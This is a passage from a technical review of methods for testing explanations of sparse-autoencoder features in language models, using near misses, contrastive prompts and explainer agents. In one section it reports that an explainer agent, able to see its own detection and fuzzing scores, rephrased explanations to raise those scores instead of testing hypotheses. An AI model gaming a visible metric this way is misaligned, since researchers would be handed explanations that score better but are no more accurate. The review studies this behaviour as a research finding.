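For the next test, which needs no writer model, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that most strongly activated each candidate in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 non-reasoning texts and compared the candidate's activations with those on 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight kinds of insertion, such as putting three tokens (about 5% of a 64-token text) at the start, replacing random words with them or adding a three-token phrase.

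They calculated d again, this time between altered and unaltered texts, and classified each feature by the insertion with the largest effect. An effect counts as large if d is at least 0.8, medium if it is at least 0.5 and small if it is at least 0.2. The table sums each model's results over its layers and both reasoning collections, so a feature chosen with both collections counts twice. The last column gives the number of features that went on to the test with written texts.

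| Model | Candidates | Large effect | Medium or small effect | Little or no effect | Tested with written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 600 | 224 (37%) | 178 (30%) | 198 (33%) | 117 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 319 (53%) | 179 (30%) | 102 (17%) | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 71 (36%) | 65 (33%) | 64 (32%) | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 63 (32%) | 87 (44%) | 50 (25%) | 37 |
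| Gemma-2-9B | 178 | 12 (7%) | 67 (38%) | 99 (56%) | 40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 3 (2%) | 96 (48%) | 101 (51%) | 40 |

The main experiments used the first three models. In each of their 14 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. Across all 14, 74% did, but only 44% showed a large one. If activations were normally distributed, an altered text would activate the feature more strongly than an unaltered one 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, and 71% of the time at a d of 0.8. Small effects are therefore weak evidence that a feature merely detects words. They are unlikely to be chance, though, because with 500 texts in each group the standard error of d is about 0.06, and even the best of eight insertions would rarely reach 0.2.

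Inserted words had much less effect in the two Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of the candidates in any combination showed a large effect. The Gemma 3 result therefore does not hold for every model.

For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with the mathematics collection, the paper also reports a mean activation of 417 on unaltered text, 550 on altered text and 558 on reasoning text. It describes the last two as equal, but a few features with very high activations dominate these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests that for a typical feature the inserted words raised activation only about a third of the way from its level on unaltered text to its level on reasoning text.

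A language model reads from left to right, and "First, I need to" could begin either a proof or a list of chores. A feature that represents "reasoning is probably starting" would reasonably fire at that point. In the same set-up, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective insertion for about 70% of the features. Ma and colleagues use a deliberately strict definition that excludes such a feature. A genuine feature must fire reliably on reasoning, stay mostly inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning.

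### Texts written by Gemini

In the main experiments, inserted words had little or no effect on 364 candidates. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in all. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the top tokens and several reasoning texts with the activation at every token. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, it then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts.

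Let M be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation on it exceeded 0.5M, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 0.05M. The procedure stopped once it had three counterexamples of each type, or after ten rounds.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It fired strongly on a text that began with this phrase and described coring an apple, but not on a reworded plan for explaining what AI can do. Another feature reached about the same activation, 677, on a plan for solving a problem and on a description of wiping a table. It did not fire on a paraphrased calculation of how many stamps a girl had left after losing one.

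The team calls the apple text a false positive because they treat the feature as a detector of reasoning. Detection scoring instead treats the explanation as the classifier, which swaps the labels. The apple text becomes a false negative of the explanation "reasoning", because the feature fires on it but the explanation does not cover it. The paraphrases on which the feature does not fire become false positives, and they are the hard negatives in this experiment.

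Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 features tested in the other three models. If the 248 features were an independent random sample and the test made no mistakes, then with 95% confidence, less than about 1.2% of the features that resisted inserted words would be genuine.

Some of the test's labels could be wrong, because Gemini decided what counted as reasoning. One of its texts "without reasoning" is about checking car tyres. The speaker looks for the recommended pressure on the door label and works out which tyre looks low, which many people would call reasoning about a practical problem. Conversely, some paraphrases counted as reasoning contain none. One only states that ethical risks in AI development are greatest during data collection, so a genuine reasoning feature should not activate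 on it. The stamp paraphrase, which clearly involves a calculation, and the text about wiping a table, which does not, are better evidence.

The stopping rule is also lenient towards the writer, who gets up to 50 attempts of each type over ten rounds and needs only three successes. If one attempt in ten worked, the writer would still reach three successes 89% of the time. A few exceptions refute the claim that a feature always follows reasoning, but they don't show how often it fails to. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for feminine pronouns, would show whether any feature can pass.

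### Why wording and reasoning are hard to separate

Ma and colleagues note that reasoning traces have to use language and that wording and reasoning often occur together, so a feature may respond to both. Reasoning may also be spread over many features, with no single feature tracking it. The researchers say their results rule out neither possibility. The results are evidence against interpreting a single feature, chosen by comparing activations, as a representation of reasoning itself.

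The paper offers a reason why SAEs might learn the typical words instead of the reasoning. Suppose the activation vector on a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g varies from text to text over m other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. A penalty of strength λ on the size of each coefficient reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue therefore keeps the coefficient a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. The rest has a typical size of only b/√m in each direction, so most of it disappears when m is large.

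For example, let a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1 in size, and the penalty removes any below 0.2, so together they keep about 1.2% of their squared length.

The team acknowledges that this calculation is idealised. It assumes that the SAE already has the right directions and that reasoning varies equally along all of them. If a model represented a kind of reasoning along one stable direction, the penalty would preserve that reasoning as well as it preserves the word "wait".

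### Test texts for neurons and for word senses

OpenAI researchers used written test texts before SAEs were common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 explained individual neurons in GPT-2. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, found the "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that explanations were too broad. The team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran GPT-2 on them and had GPT-4 revise its explanation using the resulting activations. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that this raised the scores but did not say by how much. A higher score does not necessarily mean a narrower explanation, because the team scored explanations by simulation, and the broad explanation "the word stop" already scored well by that method.

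In the same year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations by checking which strings a neuron fires on, and found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. One of its examples is the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003". Near misses are easy to write for an explanation this exact, because changing the year in an activating string to 1999 or 2004 puts it just outside the range.

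*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in language models, builds its hard negatives from words with several meanings. Its concepts are feature explanations from Neuronpedia, 500 for each of four model layers. For each concept, GPT-4o mini lists up to ten related words, looks for an unrelated second meaning of each, and checks that this meaning doesn't overlap with the concept. It then answers an instruction using such a word in its second meaning. For the concept "bank loans", it might choose "interest" and write about somebody's interest in fossils.

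These texts can reveal when an explanation names one meaning of a word but the feature responds to the word in any sense. They would not help with the "stop" feature, which depends on a particular word coming before "stop", not on what "stop" means.

AxBench also labels its texts differently. A text is positive if GPT-4o mini wrote it to contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires. AxBench then uses the feature's activation to detect the concept, and SAE features had an average AUROC of 0.695. The average rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the best feature for each concept, instead of the feature the explanation was written for. Many explanations therefore described some other feature better than their own, at least on these texts. Wu and colleagues accept that weak explanations partly caused the low SAE scores.

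AxBench reports no separate results for hard negatives, so it does not show how much harder they are than ordinary ones. A classifier that only counts words scored an AUROC of 0.914 on the mixed test, which suggests that much of the test was easy. Like the false-positive rate, AUROC on a mixed set is a weighted average of the results on ordinary and hard negatives. If a quarter of the negatives were hard, the classifier could score 0.914 overall with a perfect score on ordinary negatives and only 0.656 on hard ones.

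Separate results for the ordinary and hard negatives would be especially useful here because GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and the hard negatives, while the model under study wrote the ordinary negatives. A detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o mini's style and do well on the ordinary negatives without detecting the concept. This shortcut would fail on the hard negatives.

### Whether models can write near misses

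In a 2024 post, EleutherAI considered asking a model for counterexamples but expected difficulties. It reported that models were not good at consistently writing negations or texts that almost contain a concept. The post gives no figures.

More recently, Ma and colleagues reported how many rounds Gemini needed for 153 features. It finished 31% of them in one round and another 44% in two, while three features reached the ten-round limit. Finishing in two rounds requires at least three successes in ten attempts of each type. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 42% would be enough to finish three quarters of the features within two rounds.

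A writer that fails more than half the time is still useful when the subject model checks every text. The ability to write near misses therefore matters less than EleutherAI's remark might suggest, as long as some attempts succeed. But Gemini's task was easier in one respect, because its texts without reasoning only had to contain the pattern it hypothesized for the feature. To test its new explanations, such as "the phrase First, I need to", it would have to write the near misses that EleutherAI had in mind, which fit the explanation but do not activate the feature.

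### Written and retrieved negatives

The main advantage of writing a counterexample is that the writer can change one thing and leave the rest alone. A retrieved sentence usually differs from an activating one in many ways, even when a search selects it for similarity, as in the work of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi. If the feature fires on "Please don't stop the car" and not on "Please do stop the car", the change from "don't" to "do" must be responsible.

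Gemini's paraphrases do not use this advantage, because they typically replace the first person, the sequence words and much of the vocabulary at once. They show that the feature does not depend on the content of the reasoning, but not which change stopped it from activating. This may be why Gemini gives several features nearly the same description, that they respond to first-person planning with phrases like "I need to". Changing one phrase at a time could show whether these features differ.

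Texts written as counterexamples can also be unnatural. The prompts for AxBench explicitly allow text that does not fully make sense. In the study of reasoning features, one text describes how somebody "first comprehensively filtered the water supply", and others are printed with asterisks around the cue words. A feature may behave differently on such text than on anything in the corpus, so if it does not activate, the cause may be the odd style rather than the condition being tested.

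The results also depend on which examples the writer comes up with. EleutherAI points out that a model asked for examples of the "stop" feature might write only sentences with "don't" and none with "won't". Gemini sometimes repeated itself. For one feature, two of the three published paraphrases subtract 27 from 100 in almost the same words, so they add little independent evidence. A search through a corpus can find cases that a writer would not think of.

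Like other hard negatives, counterexamples written to break an explanation do not measure the explanation's precision on the corpus, because a set of three may represent a common kind of text or one that almost never occurs.

Editing real text combines some of the strengths of both methods. EleutherAI suggested replacing activating tokens with synonyms, or using a language model to replace parts of the surrounding context. A tester could take an activating context from the corpus, change one word or phrase and run the subject model again. The edited text stays close to natural text and differs from the original in a known way. The tester still has to read it to check whether it fits the explanation, because changing a single word can affect that too.

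## Writing explanations with near misses in view

Most of the near misses described so far test a finished explanation, but a researcher can also show them to the explainer before it writes one. In contrastive explanation generation, the explainer receives activating contexts alongside similar non-activating ones and has to state the difference. In image models, this makes explanations more specific and raises most scores a little. The evidence for language models is weaker because the published tests either contain no near misses or use the same kind that shaped the explanation.

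### The "stop" example as two prompts

Suppose an explainer receives four activating contexts for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't":

- "The children won't stop asking questions."
- "Don't stop taking the tablets without advice."
- "My phone won't stop ringing."
- "Please don't stop on my account."

A second prompt contains the same four and adds four contexts on which the feature is inactive:

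- "The bus stop is outside the library."
- "Please stop the car."
- "I never stop for lunch."
- "Keep taking the tablets until Friday."

| Hypothesis | Fits the first prompt? | Near miss in the second prompt that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | Yes | "The bus stop is outside the library." |
| "stop" as a verb | Yes | "Please stop the car." |
| "stop" after any negation | Yes | "I never stop for lunch." |
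| something that carries on | Yes | "Keep taking the tablets until Friday." |
| "stop" after a word ending in "n't" | Yes | None |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Yes | None |

All six hypotheses are consistent with the first prompt, and an explainer that has to be brief may well choose "the word stop". Only two are consistent with the second prompt. They make different predictions for "I can't stop", which neither prompt contains, so the explainer would still have to guess.

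Four random contexts would probably have ruled out none of the six. Unmatched negatives can still help with cruder mistakes. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image models, gave a model both the images that activate a feature most and those that activate it least. This brought a substantial gain, but the least-activating images could not separate confounded features.

### Delphi's contrastive explainer

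Delphi's ContrastiveExplainer, which it uses with FAISS negatives, puts activating and non-activating contexts into one prompt. According to *Automated Interpretability*, this is meant to make the explainer less likely to describe something that also occurs where the feature is inactive.

The documentation's example allows up to 15 activating and five non-activating contexts, with a threshold of 0.3. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes Delphi's usual format, which marks a token for the explainer if its activation exceeds 0.3 times the highest activation in that context. The threshold presumably does the same here. The same paper gives Delphi's default as 40 activating contexts and reports that results are flat between 10 and 60, so using only 15 should make little difference.

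Five negatives may be too few for a feature like "stop". If 3.6% of the retrieved contexts contain "stop" without activating the feature, as in the earlier calculation, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the five does. With 50 negatives the chance would be 84%, but the prompt would be much longer. Five should be more useful for a feature that activates on a topic.

The documentation reports no scores for the ContrastiveExplainer, and there seems to be no published comparison with Delphi's default explainer.

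### Contrastive Semantic Projection in image models

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) measured how contrasting examples affect explanations of image models. It studied neurons in two image classifiers and SAE features in CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in the same space. One of its examples is a unit that fires on cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so an explainer that sees only the unit's top images may call it a "cat" unit.

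The team took the 30 images that activate a unit most. For each one, they searched the images that activate the unit less than its average and chose the one with the most similar CLIP embedding. The match for a cat in a carton might be a cat on a sofa. Pairing each activating image with its own match avoids the blended query that Minder and colleagues' joined string can produce.

The team used the pairs in two ways. In the simpler one, which resembles Delphi's, a vision-language model saw nine activating images and their nine matches, and proposed three concepts present in all the activating images and absent from the matches. For 200 SAE features, this produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only activating images. Contrast therefore reduced the repetition that McCann calls descriptive collision. The labels also followed the features' activations more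 closely for all but one of the vision-language models tested, and the largest gain was over 18%. But the method suits features with one meaning, because it requires a concept present in all the activating images, and a feature for both buffers and Buffy has no such concept.

The other use gives the paper its title. Here the method chooses a label from a fixed list by comparing embeddings. Let φ(x⁺) be the embedding of an activating image and φ(x⁻) that of its match, both of length 1. The method computes

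v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻),

where the angle brackets denote the dot product and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. It adds up v over all pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and picks the label whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

Suppose φ(x⁺) = 0.6·carton + 0.8·cat, where "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and φ(x⁻) = cat. Then

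v = 0.6·carton + 0.8(1 − γ)·cat.

When γ = 0, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6. When γ = 0.5, "cat" drops to 0.4 while "carton" stays at 0.6, and when γ = 1, the score for "cat" falls to 0.

Bouanani and colleagues compared this projection with three methods that use no matched images: SemanticLens, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations. The table averages the results over two classifiers and two SAEs, with about 200 units from each. The possible labels were class names from a large image collection.

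| Method | Activation on generated images, % of maximum | AUROC against random images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| Projection, γ = 1 | 40.9 | 0.87 | 0.242 |

For the first score, an image generator drew pictures from each label, and the team measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit. This score works much like precision: a label that is too broad produces pictures that leave the unit inactive, but a label that is too narrow is not penalised, so the projection could have raised its score just by making labels narrower. The AUROC measures how well the unit's activation separates the generated pictures from 500 random photographs, which are easy negatives. The last score is the correlation, over held-out real images, between the unit's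 activation and another model's judgement of how well each image fits the label. It penalises labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. The projection scores barely higher than two of the other methods on it and lower than the third. Linear Explanations has an advantage on this score because it fits the whole range of activations.

Contrast helped more in some individual cases. Other methods labeled one SAE feature "spider" or "garden spider", while the projection labeled it "spider web". One of the feature's top images shows a web without a spider, which supports the projection's label.

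The projection can also remove too much. For a feature that fires on elephants, the matches were other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting them removed much of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

### The melanoma study

Bouanani and colleagues also applied the method to a model for skin lesions, including melanoma. They examined 64 SAE features, with 16 matched pairs each, using about 25,000 close-up photographs. GPT-5.2 proposed the labels because the vision-language models they had used earlier gave generic, non-medical ones. No suitable image generator was available, so the only score was the correlation on real images.

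The correlation averaged 0.165 across the projection at two strengths and the three other methods when the only possible labels were the eight diagnoses in the collection. Adding labels written from activating images alone raised it to 0.183, and adding labels written with contrasting images raised it to 0.217. Most of the gain therefore came from showing GPT-5.2 the contrasting images.

The projection itself worked less reliably. With the contrastive labels, it reached 0.253 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.216 at full strength, while CLIP-Dissect reached 0.229. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the lead over CLIP-Dissect at γ = 0.5 could be chance. That value of γ was also the best of ten the team tried on this task.

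Full projection did badly because the activating photographs and their matches are so alike, with an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full projection leaves only 1 − 0.96², or 8%, of the squared length of the activating image's embedding, and incidental differences can dominate what remains. At γ = 0.5, about 31% remains. The closest matches can therefore be the worst ones to subtract, even though they make the strictest negatives for a test.

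In one successful case, several methods labelled a feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photograph was taken. The matched images were taken with the same technique, and the projection produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks". The study did not test whether such labels help doctors.

### Agents that look for their own near misses

An explainer can also write near misses, observe the activations and revise its explanation, much as GPT-4 did for Bills and colleagues. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, organise this as a loop in which GPT-5 plays four roles:

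1. The explainer reads the ten strongest activating texts and proposes four hypotheses. Its instructions require at least one to be a negative control, a claim about what should leave the feature inactive.
2. The designer writes a short text to test a hypothesis.
3. The analyser compares the feature's activation on the text with the prediction.
4. The reviewer accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and asks for another text.

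Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature of Qwen3-4B covered all English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a feature about locks in program code, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and added to the explanation that everyday uses of "lock" do not activate the feature.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia-style ones, also written by GPT-5, for ten random features in each of four layers of three models. They measured generative accuracy by having a language model write sentences from each explanation and calculating the share that activated the feature at more than half the strength of its top example. SAGE averaged 0.59 over the 12 layers, compared with 0.30 for the Neuronpedia-style explanations. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted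 and true activations on held-out texts, showed a smaller gap, with 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the Neuronpedia-style explanations.

SAGE's larger gain is on generative accuracy, the score that most resembles its own procedure. In each round, SAGE writes a text from a hypothesis and checks whether the feature fires, and the test measures generative accuracy in almost exactly the same way. Like the activation on generated images, this score does not penalise an explanation for being too narrow. The predictive test draws its texts from groups with high, medium and low activation, so it apparently includes no text on which the feature never fires. Neither score measures whether a reader of SAGE's explanations would reject near misses.

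On the discussion forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent they built on Delphi. They first checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate, seven of them for being too broad or too narrow. Their agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can write four kinds of test: texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ in one element, and texts meant to refute the current hypothesis. For a feature about recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate it.

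The agent scored slightly lower than Delphi on 27 features. The table also includes explanations by human experts, who could test their own prompts and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

The agent's records suggest that its extra tests did not raise the detection and fuzzing scores because it could see those scores while it worked and tended to try to raise them instead of testing hypotheses. For one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased the explanation 45 times for a two-point gain. It also sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one, and it forgot early findings until Parkhamchuk and Payne gave it a tool for saving notes. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the explanation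 with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

The post does not specify which negatives the scorer used. If they were random, learning that the feature is inactive on text about music videos would have improved the agent's score very little, if at all, since random text seldom mentions them. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so explaining all of the roughly 16,000 features in the SAE under study would cost more than $6,000 even at the lower figure.

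*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent rewarded for locating a feature's boundary. DAFI writes prompts that fit its explanation and others that fall just outside it. Activation coverage is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires, and boundary rejection is the share of outside prompts on which it stays inactive. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. In a run with 250 features, revision raised coverage from 0.87 to 0.94 and boundary rejection from 0.80 to 0.93.

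DAFI revised its explanations for up to ten rounds using this score, and SAGE did not, so the comparison favours DAFI. Even DAFI's first drafts scored 82.1%, perhaps partly because its instructions call for explicit exclusions from the start.

### Overfitting to the near misses shown

An explainer that must say how the activating contexts differ from the near misses may pick the wrong difference. If every near miss in the "stop" prompt is about traffic, such as "bus stop" and "stop the car", and none of the activating contexts is, then "the word stop, but not in traffic" fits every example in the prompt, even when the feature depends on some other difference.

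If 10% of the feature's activating contexts concern traffic, as in "Don't stop on the motorway", and so do 30% of the other contexts in the corpus that contain "stop", the faulty explanation has a recall of 0.9. If the scorer makes no mistakes, the balanced accuracies are then as follows.

| Explanation | Random negatives | "Stop" in traffic | All other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
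| "the word stop, but not in traffic" | 0.949 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty explanation scores 0.95 on new near misses of the kind the explainer saw. It scores 0.6 on a representative sample of near misses, because it wrongly accepts the 70% that have nothing to do with traffic. It also scores lower than "the word stop" on random negatives, because it loses a tenth of the recall and random text contains almost no near misses to reject.

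Some published explanations could have this fault. SAGE's explanation of one Qwen3-4B feature lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" and excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". It may accurately describe which letter sequences matter, or it may be little more than a record of the words SAGE happened to try. Only testing it on new words would show which is true.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, states that a control must preserve whatever the explanation claims is invariant. For example, a feature for a grammatical contrast should still follow that contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. The correct explanation of the "stop" feature implies that topic is irrelevant, so activating contexts and near misses should cover the same topics. One activating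 context about traffic would have ruled out "not in traffic". Matching each near miss to an activating context, as Bouanani and colleagues do with images, makes such errors less likely, and a tester can catch those that remain by measuring recall on activating contexts that the explainer has not seen.

### When the test uses the same kind of near miss

If the explainer and the scorer get their negatives by the same method, a high score may partly reflect what the explainer has learned about that method. Testing on new contexts does not remove the problem, because an explanation with "not in traffic" would keep scoring 0.95 as long as the search kept returning negatives about traffic.

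In DAFI's test, the explanation influences which negatives appear. For example, suppose the writer is given the too-narrow explanation "stop after don't" and produces five prompts just outside it, two of which contain "won't stop". The feature fires on those two, so boundary rejection is 0.6, and with perfect coverage the input score is 0.75. If "excluding bus stops and orders to stop" is added to the explanation, the writer may well use bus stops and orders for its outside prompts. The feature doesn't fire on those, so the score would rise to 1 even though the explanation still misses every "won't stop".

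DAFI's rules could encourage this. Under them, when boundary rejection is low, the agent should add explicit exclusions and write harder outside prompts. By Liu and colleagues' formula, however, a low value means that the feature fires on text outside the explanation, so the remedy would often be to broaden the explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both the explanations and the test prompts. Liu and colleagues had a different model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check other parts of DAFI's output, but not this score.

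A held-out design would separate a better explanation from one that suits a familiar test:

1. Divide the corpus by document, with one part for writing explanations and the other for scoring them.
2. For each feature, have the same explainer write three explanations from the same activating contexts: one without negatives, one with negatives found by text embedding, and one with negatives found by decoder direction. A fourth, written with random negatives, would show how much any negatives help.
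3. Have a different model score every explanation on both kinds of near miss from the second part, after checking that the feature is inactive on them.
4. Leave out test contexts that both searches return, since they would make the two tests look more alike than they are.

The table shows invented balanced accuracies for the three main explanations.

| Explainer sees | Scored on embedding negatives | Scored on decoder negatives |
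|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts only | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Also embedding negatives | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Also decoder negatives | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Here, embedding negatives in the prompt raise the score by 0.12 when the test also uses embedding negatives and by 0.02 when it uses decoder negatives, so most of the gain depends on how the negatives are chosen. A rise to 0.79 on decoder negatives would instead suggest that the explainer had found something close to the feature's real condition. The tester should also report recall and false-positive rates separately. Both columns use the same activating contexts, so a loss of recall lowers both scores by the same amount and could hide a real improvement in rejecting near misses.

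Contrastive generation could still be useful even if it produced only a small gain on the other test. Embedding negatives can show an explainer that "Keep taking the tablets" leaves the "stop" feature inactive, but they seldom include text about a bus stop. The explanation may therefore improve in one respect and still be wrong in another. If so, the explainer needs both kinds of negative, and the test needs a third kind, such as keyword matches.

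None of these studies ran the full comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest, with separate texts and models for explaining and scoring. It gave its explainers only activating contexts, so the average AUROC of 0.68 for random features could serve as a baseline for explanations written with near misses.

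## When the feature, the scorer or the sampling is at fault

A low score on hard negatives does not always mean that the explanation is poor. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. One fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The other fires only on "state".

Most people who read the first feature's activating contexts would explain it as "words beginning with 'sta'". If a tester takes negatives from the second feature, they all contain "state", so a scorer that applies the explanation correctly accepts them all. Balanced accuracy is then 0.5, although it would be close to 1 with random negatives.

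The explanation "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" would score 1 on both tests. It deserves the higher score because it better predicts when the feature fires. But the exception doesn't correspond to any concept. It comes from the SAE, and an explainer that misses it has still found the pattern. Anyone predicting the feature needs to know about the exception, but a comparison of explainers shouldn't penalize them for missing it.

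Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting. Three experts used their DECODE tool to sort features by type of failure. One expert noticed the "sta" pair by reading the two features' activating contexts side by side, since each explanation looked accurate on its own. Only 57, 18 and 42 of the SAE's 16,384 features ended up in this category in the three experts' final labels. The true number could be higher, because the tool by default shows only pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.40, and a classifier labelled the features the experts did not inspect.

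### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already described a common cause of such exceptions. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover.

Their main example is the word "short". Ideally, two features would fire on it, one for words that start with S and one for "short" itself. Let s and w be their directions, perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose that the model's activation on "short" is s + w. The two features reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (s + w)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Training penalises the total activation, so it favours the single feature. The S feature then does not fire on "short", and the "short" feature also carries the information that the word starts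 with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the general concept stopped firing wherever the specific one was present. The general concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so the feature missed a fifth of the general concept's cases. A correct description of the general concept would therefore have only 80% precision as an explanation of that feature.

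In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the team found a feature that identified tokens starting with S (F1 score 0.81) but did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Setting this feature to zero had a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the team removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before setting it to zero, which shows that this direction was responsible. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

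Absorption can turn texts that contain the right concept into hard negatives. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that does not fire on "Lily" because another feature covers that name. "Lily closed the window" fits the explanation "female names" and closely resembles the activating contexts, so a search for similar text may well return it. The scorer then marks it as a match, and the test counts a false positive. The usual check that the feature is inactive would remove the contaminated contexts in EleutherAI's test, but it would keep this sentence because the general feature does not fire on it.

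Detection scoring may hide such gaps when the concept is common. If 7% of tokens start with S, about 89% of 32-token contexts that contain "short" also contain another token starting with S, and the general feature fires on that token. Female names are rarer, so a context with "Lily" is more likely to contain no other female name.

A tester can look for absorption by listing the other features that fire on the false positives. Searching by decoder direction may miss the absorbing feature. For example, the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. It matched the general feature's usual contribution to that direction only because it fired about five times as strongly.

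However, another feature firing on the false positives does not prove absorption. The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, yet the contexts it wrongly covers also activate other features, such as one for bus stops. An explanation is too broad when a general rule that predicts new cases, such as "after 'don't' or 'won't'", describes where the feature fires. With absorption, the boundary can only be described by naming the exception, as in "except 'state'".

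The sparsity of the SAE also affects which errors a test finds. Chanin and colleagues report that in SAEs with few active features per token, first-letter features tended to miss many tokens that start with their letter but seldom fired on other tokens. In SAEs with many active features, the reverse held. The explanation "starts with S" would therefore produce mostly false positives in the sparser SAEs and mostly false negatives in the denser ones, so hard negatives would penalise it more in the sparser SAEs.

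### Features that fire unreliably

Testing a feature without using its explanation rules out a bad explanation as the cause of a failure. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts with the same meaning as a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired. Many features that seemed interpretable often failed to fire on the new texts. Human raters confirmed that these texts resembled the originals, but the raters could miss the same condition the model missed, such as when a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't". On average, features responded less reliably in wider SAEs, so this problem may be more common there.

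Other features have no clear pattern, so no short explanation of them could pass a strict test. The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study put 43% to 46% of the features in this category. These figures are rough, because the experts' hand-assigned labels agreed only moderately well with a reference set, with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 averaged over the categories, and the classifier's labels scored just 0.23 to 0.29. One of the researchers made the reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

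A rule based only on scores recognised 10% of the patternless features in the reference set, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. The rule classified 58% of these features as having good explanations. Random negatives may have contributed to these errors, but so may the rule's low threshold, which accepted any average score above 0.35 even though guessing would give 0.5.

### Contexts just below the cut-off

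As with near misses chosen by activation value, a negative just below the cut-off may be a faint but real example of the concept.

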